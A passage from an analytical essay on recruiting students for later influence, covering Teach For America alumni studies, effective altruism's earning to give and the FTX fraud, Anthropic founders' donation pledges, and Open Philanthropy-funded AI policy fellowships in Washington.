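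Dobbie and Fryer estimate that serving in TFA made people 43 percentage points more likely to work in education soon afterwards. Crossing the admission cutoff raised the chance of serving by 36 points, which implies a raw gap in education work of only about 15 points (0.43 × 0.36). Dividing that gap by 0.36 to get the estimate also magnifies chance errors almost threefold. The estimate applies only to borderline applicants. It excludes people with interviews so strong that TFA would have taken them in any year, and they may be the most likely to run a school system later.

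### Beliefs about disadvantage

Dobbie and Fryer surveyed 2007 applicants to Teach For America a year or two after those who served had finished. Serving made them 36 percentage points more likely to believe that the achievement gap between rich and poor pupils is solvable, and 38 points more likely to call teachers the most important influence on a pupil's success. It had no clear effect on political beliefs, although the survey could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

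Only 31 per cent of the 2007 applicants replied, and some of the estimates look too big. By one estimate, serving made people 65 percentage points more likely to disagree strongly that teachers can do very little for most of their pupils. But 53 per cent of respondents below the cutoff already disagreed strongly, and the two figures add up to 118 per cent. This is not quite a contradiction, because the figures describe slightly different groups, but it makes the size of the effect less credible than its direction.

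*When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (Mo and Conn, 2018) applied the cutoff method to a much larger survey, of over 32,000 TFA applicants, and found smaller effects in the same direction. Conn said in a Vanderbilt University announcement (2017) that people who served became more likely to see the outside barriers that hold poor people back. *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs about Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2020) reports these effects in more detail, measuring agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Serving lowered agreement by about 10 points with the claim that poor families value education less than richer ones, and raised agreement by 11 points with the claim that every child could get an excellent education.

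The best-supported claim about TFA alumni is that the programme changes their attitudes. Two teams with separate surveys agree on this, and the larger survey included people who had finished teaching about six years earlier. But about a fifth of the applicants Conn and colleagues approached completed their survey, and former TFA teachers may have given answers they thought reflected well on the programme.

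### Whether alumni do more

Kopp hoped TFA would do more than change opinions. After reading Doug McAdam's book on Freedom Summer, she asked him to find out whether TFA had the same lasting effect on its teachers. He and Cynthia Brandt surveyed everyone TFA accepted between 1993 and 1998. *Assessing the Effects of Voluntary Youth Service* (2009), their article on the survey, compares people who completed the two years with those who left early and those who declined the offer. According to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Gauging the dedication of teacher corps grads* (2010), nearly 45 per cent replied, including 1,538 who had finished, 324 who had left early and 634 who had declined.

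Kopp did not get the answer she wanted. People who had completed the programme were less active in civic life than those who had turned it down, though all the groups were far more active than other people their age. According to the Hechinger Report's *Teach For America results*, 82 per cent of those who declined had done some voluntary service since, against 73 per cent of those who finished. The Fordham Institute reported that 89 per cent of those who finished had voted in the last presidential election, against 92 per cent of all three groups together, and concluded that TFA picks people who are already civic-minded. Those who finished did express more commitment to civic life, but McAdam and Brandt thought this mostly reflected their current ties to TFA.

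In an interview with Gibson (2010), *The Problem of Solo Civic Engagement*, McAdam attributed the gap to a disillusioned minority of just under 20 per cent (15 per cent according to a summary on the blog Understanding Society). These people had come to see educational inequality as too big for TFA's approach and felt they had been ineffective teachers. Without them, the remaining alumni were as active as the people who had declined. This comparison favours TFA because it excludes the unhappiest people from the alumni group only, and a movement assessing its recruitment also has to count the recruits it puts off.

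McAdam thought isolation was part of the problem. Freedom Summer volunteers had lived together in a hostile state, whereas many TFA teachers spent two years planning lessons alone late at night. If he is right, student groups that recruit for later influence should care whether their members keep working together.

A serious weakness of the study is that people who turned TFA down chose to do so, perhaps because they already had other service work they cared about more. Dobbie and Fryer object that this kind of self-selection prevents any conclusion about cause. A more recent study of TFA applicants, *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout*, reached the opposite conclusion on voting. Kopp objected that McAdam and Brandt had ignored TFA's core mission of producing leaders who act on educational inequality. Higgins also defended the programme, saying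 it was "not trying to make global citizens". Both had a point, though the survey did count service related to schools.

### Careers in education

The cutoff evidence on careers in education favours TFA. Dobbie and Fryer found that serving made people 43 points more likely to work in education and 37 points more likely to work in a school. They found similar results for people who applied between 2003 and 2006, though they had to use a less convincing method for those years. However, TFA teachers leave the classroom sooner than other teachers. In New York City, about 25 per cent are still teaching in their fifth year, against 43 per cent of other teachers, according to Columbia Political Review's *Beyond Two Years* (2025). The two findings are compatible because most applicants near the cutoff would never have become teachers without TFA.

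It is less clear what recruits would have done without TFA. McAdam and Brandt also counted jobs in the helping professions, including teaching and non-profit work, and people who had completed TFA were the least likely of the three groups to hold one. When Dobbie and Fryer asked applicants to choose between teaching in a city school and a finance job at the same salary, almost everyone chose teaching, whether or not they had served. TFA may therefore have drawn many of its recruits into schools from other kinds of public service. That would still be a gain for a movement concerned only with schools, but a smaller gain for society than if they would all have gone into banking.

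The best evidence on who rose to senior posts comes from Higgins and colleagues, since neither cutoff study measures this. They listed 49 prominent education organisations founded after 1989, including charter-school chains, training programmes and software firms, and looked up where the 71 founders had worked before. Seven of the organisations, or about 15 per cent, had a founder who had been through TFA. No other past employer was linked to more than two of the organisations. Chicago's public schools, with about 41,000 employees, and the consulting firm McKinsey, with about 17,000, were each linked to two.

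Higgins and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether TFA's training, its choice of recruits or its connections explain this. Their method also starts from successful founders and works backwards, like the counts of senators who went to Ivy-Plus colleges. Even if ten of TFA's roughly 20,000 alumni had founded organisations on the list, that would be only one in 2,000. Several of the organisations were also closely related. For example, the list has separate entries for KIPP, a charter-school chain that two TFA alumni started, and for its Washington branch.

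Founding an organisation is also much quicker than being promoted. The two alumni started KIPP in 1994, four years after TFA's first teachers started work, and by 2011 it had 99 schools. About 23 per cent of the founders in the study had held only one previous job. Mike Johnston, who taught in Mississippi from 1997, joined the Colorado senate 12 years later.

The table shows TFA's own counts of alumni in prominent positions. The first four counts come from Columbia Political Review, which gives a total of 66,000 alumni. The last comes from an interview with TFA's previous chief executive in Education Week (2025). TFA decides who counts as a leader, and elected posts range from local school boards to Congress.

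| Position | Alumni, by TFA's count | Share of 66,000 |
|---|---|---|
| School leaders | 1,410 | 1 in 47 |
| Policy and advocacy leaders | 1,400 | 1 in 47 |
| School system leaders | 1,000 | 1 in 66 |
| Elected leaders | 270 | 1 in 240 |
| State education commissioners, past and present | 12 | 1 in 5,500 |

Twelve state commissioners is a lot for one organisation when there are 50 states. But TFA accepts only about 12 per cent of its applicants, and chooses them partly for their record of leadership, so some would have risen without it. Ambitious students may also be more likely to join. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who taught for TFA, told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin that joining was "part of climbing up the elite ladder".

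Researchers could test this with TFA's admission scores and without a survey, since the names of elected officials are public. They would need a large sample, because at a rate of one in 240, a thousand people who served would include only about four elected leaders.

### Laws and school systems

The evidence that alumni have changed policy consists mostly of individual cases. In Colorado, Johnston wrote the state's law on evaluating teachers, according to Bellwether (2015), an education consultancy. His part in it is clear because legislators' names are on their bills, but it is much harder to tell whether he would have written the same law without TFA. Conn and colleagues found that, on average, serving in TFA doesn't change people's support for a closely related idea, paying teachers according to their pupils' results. TFA might have helped Johnston reach the senate without giving him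 his views.

Teach For America (2024) cites research that found its alumni were central to a policy returning control of New Orleans schools from the state to the local school board. John White, who joined TFA in 1999, had earlier headed the Recovery School District, the state body that ran many of those schools. A count of TFA alumni with influence in New Orleans would therefore include both those who helped run the state system and those who helped end it.

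Sohoni's main example is Washington, D.C., which has had one of the fastest-improving urban school systems over the past two decades. Alumni have worked there as teachers, principals, chancellors and deputy mayors. He also mentions Louisiana, where pupils have almost made up the learning they lost in the pandemic. But he already knew that results had improved in these places, and a fair test would include every district that alumni have run. He concedes that the last decade has been weak for pupils nationally, while the number of alumni has more than doubled, from 32,000 in 2014 to nearly 70,000. This hardly counts against TFA, since its alumni are few compared with the country's three million or so teachers, but it does show that growth in the number of alumni is a poor measure of how schools are doing.

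### Whether the influence helped

People who accept that alumni have influence still disagree about whether it has done any good. They mostly argue about charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently of the local district, and about using test results to judge teachers. Supporters of charters say they give poor families an alternative to a failing local school, while opponents say they take pupils and money from the schools everyone else depends on. Supporters of stricter evaluation want schools to identify and replace bad teachers. Opponents reply that test scores are too noisy for that and can penalise people who teach the hardest classes.

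Critics accuse TFA of sending outsiders to impose one side of this argument. T. Jameson Brewer, who edited a book of essays by disenchanted alumni, told Education Week (2016) that its message to a community was "you as a community can't solve things for yourselves". He thought alumni had accepted a myth of the failed school and then sought elected office to act on it. In *Reframing Teach For America*, Scott, Trujillo and Rivera (2016) argue that researchers should study the organisation as a political and social movement with its own ideology. Critics on the right have also complained that TFA "went woke", as Hess put it to Sohoni. Sohoni replied that people agree on more than they admit, such as wanting children to read by about age nine.

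The charge that alumni share a single ideology fits the famous charter founders better than alumni in general. Johnston is a Democrat, while another alumnus, Rob Bryan, was a Republican legislator in North Carolina. Alex Caputo-Pearl, who joined TFA in its first year, became president of the Los Angeles teachers' union, although teachers' unions have criticised TFA for decades. Conn and colleagues also compared applicants near the admission cutoff and found that serving lowered average support for expanding charter schools from 66 to 54 on a 100-point scale, and for vouchers, which help poor families pay for private schools, from 60 to 49. These results are for borderline applicants, and the few alumni who go on to run school systems may think differently.

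This dispute is about the sign of the counterfactual difference in the formula for a recruit's expected influence, and counting alumni in office cannot settle it. Someone who thinks that charter schools help poor children should count KIPP as a large success for TFA and the average change in TFA teachers' opinions as a small failure. An opponent of charters should reverse these judgments, even if both people accept every figure in TFA's table.

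Better evidence about charters and teacher evaluation would settle part of the argument. The rest depends on whether school boards would have appointed similar reformers anyway. To measure alumni's effect, researchers would have to compare how pupils' results changed after alumni took over districts with how they changed in similar districts that chose somebody else. TFA's aim of an excellent education for every child is too broad to settle the argument, because alumni who open charter schools and those who campaign against them can both sincerely claim to be pursuing it.

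## Finance: earning to give and Sam Bankman-Fried

EA uses the term "earning to give" for taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. A movement that persuades a student to do this can add up her donations, which is easier than measuring influence over schools. She also doesn't have to win an election before she can contribute.

### The argument for earning to give

80,000 Hours' *Today Show* (2011) claims that taking a lucrative job and paying for several charity workers does several times as much good as becoming a charity worker. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gave the full argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could either work as a doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year or take a job that pays $150,000, live on $50,000 and donate the rest.

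Her donations would pay for two charity workers. She could give to the best charity she knows of, whereas a job-seeker is limited to charities with vacancies. She could also switch if she later decided another cause mattered more. Finally, MacAskill argues that charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turns hers down, somebody nearly as good will take it. If she would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, her choice saves one. Somebody else would take the lucrative job too, but that person would probably give little to charity, so nearly all of Sophie's donations are extra. In the formula for a recruit's expected influence, the counterfactual difference is about 0.1 for Sophie as a doctor and close to 1 for her as a donor.

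MacAskill then multiplied three factors to estimate that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by earning to give as by working for a charity. She could pay for two charity workers, and she could fund them at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. Half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her, which doubles the advantage again. The factor of ten comes from the choice of charity and has little to do with finance. For a graduate who can get a job at one of the best charities, that factor disappears and the advantage of earning to give falls to four.

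The argument also assumes a supply of good charity workers who lack only a salary. *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited*, an early critique on the EA Forum, considers a donor who gives away half of a finance income of around $500,000 a year, which only about 1 per cent of Americans earn. It argues that anyone who could earn that much without a special gift for finance would be much more capable than the average non-profit worker, and might do more good than two or three such workers by working on a problem directly.

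80,000 Hours moved towards this view. In November 2015 Benjamin Todd published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. According to a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, MacAskill admitted that pushing earning to give so heavily had been "a marketing strategy" and possibly a mistake, though 80,000 Hours had believed that a large proportion of people should do it. 80,000 Hours' current guide, *Earning to give*, says that earning to give isn't typically the best way to make a difference, but is worth considering for people who suit a high-earning job or can't find a good job working directly on a problem.

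The advice on harmful jobs has changed too. MacAskill argued in his paper that it is often better to earn more in a "morally controversial" career, such as engineering for a petrochemical company, because somebody else would otherwise take the job and do the same harm. He ruled out careers he called reprehensible, such as drug dealing, partly because they risked "sullying the whole idea" of giving. 80,000 Hours now advises against any job the reader thinks is harmful.

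### Sam Bankman-Fried

In 2012, MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried, a physics student at MIT who already cared about animal welfare and was thinking of working for a charity. Over lunch, MacAskill explained earning to give. Bankman-Fried later said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

Bankman-Fried joined Jane Street, a New York trading firm, in 2014. Michael Lewis's biography *Going Infinite* (2023) gives his pay as $300,000 in his first year and $600,000 in his second, and he donated about half his salary. That would be around $450,000 over two years, which is generous but within the range 80,000 Hours had in mind.

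In 2017 he left, worked briefly at CEA and then founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with colleagues and lenders from the movement. Bitcoin was selling for more in Japan than in the United States, and Alameda moved up to $25 million a day to profit from the gap. In 2018 several senior colleagues, also from EA, left after a dispute over how he ran the firm.

Bankman-Fried opened the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. By January 2022 investors valued it at $32 billion, and Forbes estimated his fortune at about $26 billion at its peak. This took ten years from the lunch at MIT, while a student might need two decades or more to reach the Senate.

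The FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million in grants by September. FTX and Alameda also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried gave about $5 million to groups supporting Joe Biden in 2020 and roughly $40 million in disclosed donations before the 2022 midterm elections. A committee he funded spent over $10 million on Carrick Flynn's unsuccessful campaign for Congress. Prosecutors later said he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political contributions.

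In early November 2022 a news report showed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had invented. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay because Alameda had been using their deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. The judge put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

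Charities that had counted on Future Fund grants lost them, and some had to return money already received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return its FTX donations, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. The sum was about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

FTX's customers did much better than expected, in large part through luck. The administrators sold the Anthropic stake for about $1.3 billion, and the bankruptcy plan entitled most customers to about 118 per cent of their claims. However, the plan valued those claims at the very low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022, so customers who had held bitcoin missed its later rise.

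MacAskill's argument about replacement doesn't cover founders like Bankman-Fried. An oil company will hire another engineer if one turns it down, but FTX would not have existed if Bankman-Fried had stayed at Jane Street. A founder can make far more money than an employee, but can't claim that somebody else would have done the same harm. The usual measures of retention would not have given any warning either, because Bankman-Fried seemed devoted to the cause until the week FTX failed.

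### When one recruit supplies most of the money

80,000 Hours says a few people who earn to give could have more impact than all the others combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a movement persuades 1,000 students to earn to give. Of these, 999 take ordinary professional jobs and donate $200,000 each over their careers, about $200 million in all. The other founds a company and donates $2 billion, 91 per cent of the total. The average recruit has then given $2.2 million, 11 times as much as the typical one.

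A movement that recruited 80 students a year would need twelve and a half years to recruit 1,000. If each recruit independently has a one in 1,000 chance of making such a fortune, there is still a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them will.

Now suppose the founder is a fraud. He gives away $200 million before his company fails, and the recipients have to return $50 million. His customers permanently lose $1 billion, and the scandal leads some ordinary donors to give a total of $50 million less.

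| | Honest founder | Fraudulent founder |
|---|---|---|
| Donations from 999 ordinary recruits | $200m | $200m |
| Donations from the founder | $2,000m | $200m |
| Donations returned | 0 | −$50m |
| Ordinary donations lost | 0 | −$50m |
| Customers' losses | 0 | −$1,000m |
| Total | $2,200m | −$700m |

If a movement could average over many such founders, the strategy's gains would still exceed its losses on these figures unless about three quarters of the founders were frauds. If customers recovered none of the $8 billion, the losses would exceed the gains once 22 per cent were frauds. A real movement may only ever have two or three donors this large, so it can't rely on the average.

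Counting a customer's dollar and a charity's dollar equally may be unfair to the donor, since the charity's dollar could do much more good. In the example, the fraud leaves charities $100 million better off and customers $1 billion worse off. Anyone who thinks a charity's dollar does more than ten times as much good would have to call the fraud worthwhile, and many people in EA think the ratio is higher than that.

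Harm to the movement can reverse this result. If the scandal also cuts the chance of finding an honest $2 billion donor among the next 1,000 recruits by ten percentage points, the expected loss is $200 million. Charities are then $100 million worse off than if the fraudster had never joined, and no ratio makes the fraud worthwhile. But if the chance falls by only four points, charities come out slightly ahead again. A founder who uses such estimates to decide whether to take customers' money can choose the guess that justifies taking it. This is a good reason for 80,000 Hours' current view that doing harm "for the greater good" is almost never a good idea.

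The strategy also encourages risk-taking. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would repeatedly take a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was largely willing to keep playing. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22 per cent higher (1.02¹⁰), but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, about one in 840. Someone who cares only about expected donations has a reason to accept gambles like this, and at FTX the risk fell on customers.

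80,000 Hours is now unsure how strongly to recommend trying to become extremely rich. It suggests formal corporate governance, advisers willing to object, and advance plans for handing decisions about the money to other people. It also points out that politicians and heads of large organisations face the same temptations of power, so avoiding finance wouldn't remove the problem.

### Donors with ordinary jobs

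Most people who earn to give have regular professional jobs. 80,000 Hours' main example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, whose wife, Julia Wise, got him interested in using his career for good. They pledged to give 30 per cent of their income and often aimed for half. By December 2022 they had donated about $2 million over 13 years, half of it to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Kaufman estimated that this half had saved about 200 lives, at roughly $5,000 per life.

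Eighty couples like them would have matched the Future Fund's $160 million, and nobody would have tried to recover the money in bankruptcy court. Few people are that generous, but about 1,230 donors giving $10,000 a year would give the same amount in 13 years. A movement can plan around such donors because losing any one of them hardly matters, and their jobs offer little temptation to commit fraud.

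Kaufman stopped earning to give in 2022, when he left Google to work on detecting future pandemics in wastewater. He and Wise still donate, but much less, and they now expect to do most of their good through their work. The guide says that at Google he could cover the salaries of several non-profit chief executives, but in its example he gave $125,000 a year and one chief executive earned $65,000, so his donations would have covered fewer than two such salaries.

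### Dustin Moskovitz

Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, didn't come from student recruitment. He co-founded Facebook at Harvard in 2004, five years before MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, launched Giving What We Can. In 2011 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away his fortune. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began as a way to distribute that money. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story on KSL. That is 50 times what the Future Fund had committed when it was still making grants.

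A recruiter who had talked to Moskovitz at Harvard would have had to guess that he would become a billionaire, whereas by 2011 his wealth was public knowledge. Persuading people who are already rich, like Henry Manne's seminars for sitting judges, avoids the need to predict who will become influential. But there are few billionaires, every charity wants their attention, and the movement had nothing to offer them until it had ideas and organisations, some of which came from young people at universities.

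Moskovitz is as extreme a case as Bankman-Fried. He made his fortune honestly, and it has funded much of EA's work, but it has also left EA's charities heavily dependent on him and his wife. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient has acknowledged how much of AI safety funding comes from it and has asked other donors to correct for its blind spots.

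### Pledges from Anthropic

Those other donors may now come from Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, and 80 per cent of the total was about $21 billion. At the time of the share sale, their pledge was worth $112 billion. The share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* give nearly the same figure, since 80 per cent of about 1.7 billion shares at $83 each is $113 billion.

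*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) distinguishes this pledge from three other commitments. The values in the table are based on slightly different share prices, and the two staff figures are estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

| Commitment | Approximate value | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% | $112bn | Not legally binding; shares locked up for as long as a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | The company owns the fund and has set no timetable for giving |
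| Shares pledged by staff | $23bn | Many staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match for staff pledges | $53bn | Three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, one for newer staff |

About half the staff take part in the donation programme. The company has separately committed some smaller sums. Working charities have received very little of the money in the table, and some of it may stay in donor-advised funds, which give donors immediate tax relief but have no deadline for paying charities.

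Several of these donors pledged to give long before they were rich. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010 while still a student, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Two other founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have also signed. Infobae cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least 50 current and former Anthropic staff who have signed, while Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a Financial Times figure of more than 60.

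Amodei's case is some evidence that a promise someone makes as a student can matter a great deal 16 years later, but he seems to have found EA for himself. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's "Weird" Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal profile, says he came to it through GiveWell after his father's death in 2006. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls that when they were doctoral students sharing a car to a fellowship event, they talked about which charities did the most good. Amodei now says he isn't an effective altruist.

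Some of Anthropic's founders fit the profile a campus recruiter would look for. According to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares*, Brown studied at MIT and Kaplan at Stanford and Harvard. Christopher Olah, however, won a $100,000 Thiel fellowship at 19 to do independent research. Press accounts of the founders mention no student group that recruited them. Some of the younger staff may well have come through one, but there seems to be no published count of how many did.

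A few signatories could supply most of the money pledged through Giving What We Can, which has nearly 11,500 signatories. At the offer price, a tenth of the shares that Amodei, Brown and Clark hold is worth about $6 billion. If every other signatory gave $5,000 a year for 30 years, they would give about $1.7 billion in all, and the three would have supplied 78 per cent of the combined total.

### When AI wealth pays for AI safety

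Unlike FTX's grants, donations of Anthropic shares come from a company with a real product and revenue. Kaufman told Transformer that even if AI shares crashed, no court would claw back donations from equity that staff had earned legitimately. The worry is how the money will affect its recipients.

Anthropic wants independent bodies to review its safety claims, and requires them to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of its safety policy. He has noted that the company's staff "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviews. One EA Forum commenter quoted by Transformer expected such donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The commenter also thought critics could easily portray groups that took these donors' money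 as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, said paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

Even an honest donor who believes that companies like Anthropic should build advanced AI carefully will tend to fund people who agree, and groups that want to stop its development will get less. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna have moved their stake into a non-profit so that they don't profit personally. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, so it also has an interest in this argument.

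The founders' pledges are in shares, so a safety report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent would cut the pledges' value by about $11 billion. A charity hoping for some of that money would lose financially by publishing the report, even if no donor ever mentioned it.

Wenar still trusts the staff to keep most of their promises, and would be very enthusiastic if they spent money to improve an industry they know well. Newly rich donors could also make safety groups less dependent on Coefficient, as long as they don't simply ask Coefficient where to give. Donations for malaria nets create far less of a conflict of interest, because the charities that distribute nets don't inspect AI companies.

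AI safety groups differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety and two other non-profits had no published policy on donations from lab staff when Transformer asked in March 2026. A charity that accepts Anthropic shares could sell them at once so that its budget didn't depend on their price, but it would still have reason to hope for another gift.

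## Government: AI policy fellows and officials in Washington

Policy fellowships let donors who want to influence AI policy pay for experts to work in government now, in temporary jobs in agencies or legislative offices, instead of waiting for students to be promoted. Two non-profits run well-known fellowships for technology specialists in Washington. TechCongress has placed people in Congress since 2015. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks since 2022, mostly to work on AI and biotechnology.

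### How the fellowships work

Horizon pays its fellows for one or two years of full-time work. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Each fellow also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A mid-level fellow costs up to $153,000 in the first year, not counting Horizon's own expenses.

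Horizon trains the fellows, provides mentors and helps match each fellow with a host. Past hosts include the White House, the Pentagon, the Commerce and State Departments, Senate committees and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The host directs the fellow's work but doesn't pay a salary. TechCongress (2026) tells applicants that they will help choose an office in Congress, report to a senior staff member and do much the same work as other staff. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, this year's 15 fellows advise on subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and export controls.

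TechCongress has placed nearly 140 people in eleven years. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon's figure of over 150, which counts everyone who moved into technology policy through any of Horizon's programmes.

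Many fellows stay in the field. Horizon says that more than 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 35 alumni, out of 130 fellows (27 per cent), who became full-time congressional staff. This count leaves out alumni who took jobs in agencies, think tanks or companies.

Each year, fifteen fellows would fill 0.5 per cent of the roughly 3,000 staff openings in Congress. They matter more than this share suggests because they go to offices that work on technology. The hosts named in TechCongress' *Upskilling Government with Tech Talent* include John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, and Elizabeth Warren, one of its best-known Democrats.

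### Where the fellows come from

Neither organisation seems to publish how many of its fellows attended selective universities, or how many joined a movement as students. In its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, TechCongress seeks early- and mid-career technologists and describes past fellows by their technical experience in fields such as computer science and engineering. Horizon also advertises for people at several career stages. A researcher could probably find fellows' universities in their public profiles, but would have to ask the fellows about student groups.

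Without those figures, nobody can say how much of the fellowships' success is due to campus recruiting. One fellow may have become worried about AI in a student group at 20 and applied to Horizon at 28 because of that worry, while another may have come from a biotechnology company with no earlier contact with the movement.

The fellowships are better evidence for recruiting people mid-career than for recruiting students, because almost everyone they accept gets a policy job. Under the middle assumption used earlier for congressional staff, 0.6 of 80 typical student recruits at Ivy-Plus colleges would become staffers. At least 15 of Horizon's roughly 80 fellows have worked in congressional offices, which is 25 times as many. Student groups could narrow the gap by helping members apply for staff jobs, and they spend far less per person.

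### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three chief allies on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, also had such a fellow, who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI.

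Critics told Politico that the fellows belonged to a network that wanted Washington to concentrate on AI's long-term risks. The critics feared this focus would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. Lazzaro went further, calling the whole effort covert. The funding and placements are reported facts, but the claim that Silicon Valley was using the fellows to sway officials is an inference about motive. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, one reason people drew that inference is that Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI.

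Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was separate from the foundation, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine. He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship while working as consultants to Open Philanthropy, an arrangement meant to last until they could set up an organisation and pay the fellows directly. He also dismissed the concern that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

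Even if Levine is right, Open Philanthropy chose Horizon, which chose the fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and that Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's other foundation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. At this year's rate for a mid-level fellow, $11.8 million would pay for about 77 years of fellows' work. Horizon says it has many donors across the political spectrum, does not screen applicants for ideology and takes no policy positions.

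### The documents on Matheny's hiring

A second dispute concerns officials who were already experts when they joined the government. Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and held several senior posts in Joe Biden's White House between March 2021 and June 2022. He hired Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to describe the arrangement.

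Matheny brought Buchanan into government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money at the time, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

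These records show how Matheny hired Buchanan and who paid him, but they don't establish the headline's claim that a non-profit shaped policy. As evidence, the article cites Buchanan's help in designing limits on sales of advanced chips to China, and a later letter from Anthropic asking the Trump administration to keep such limits. But Anthropic sent the letter in 2025, more than two years after Matheny had left the White House, and many national-security hawks wanted the same policy. The newspaper itself says that links to CSET don't mean CSET's donors dictated anyone's opinions.

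Buchanan replied that he had strictly followed the law and ethics rules and had taken instructions only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Donald Trump had also used the 1970 law to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked the RAND Corporation, the research organisation that Matheny now runs, for his comments but published none. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had complained to federal agencies in 2024 that such AI fellows might be serving "their organizations' funders and not the American people".

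### What the placements changed

The executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 is a good test of what all this achieved, because it was his administration's main AI policy. Among other things, it required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute the following month.

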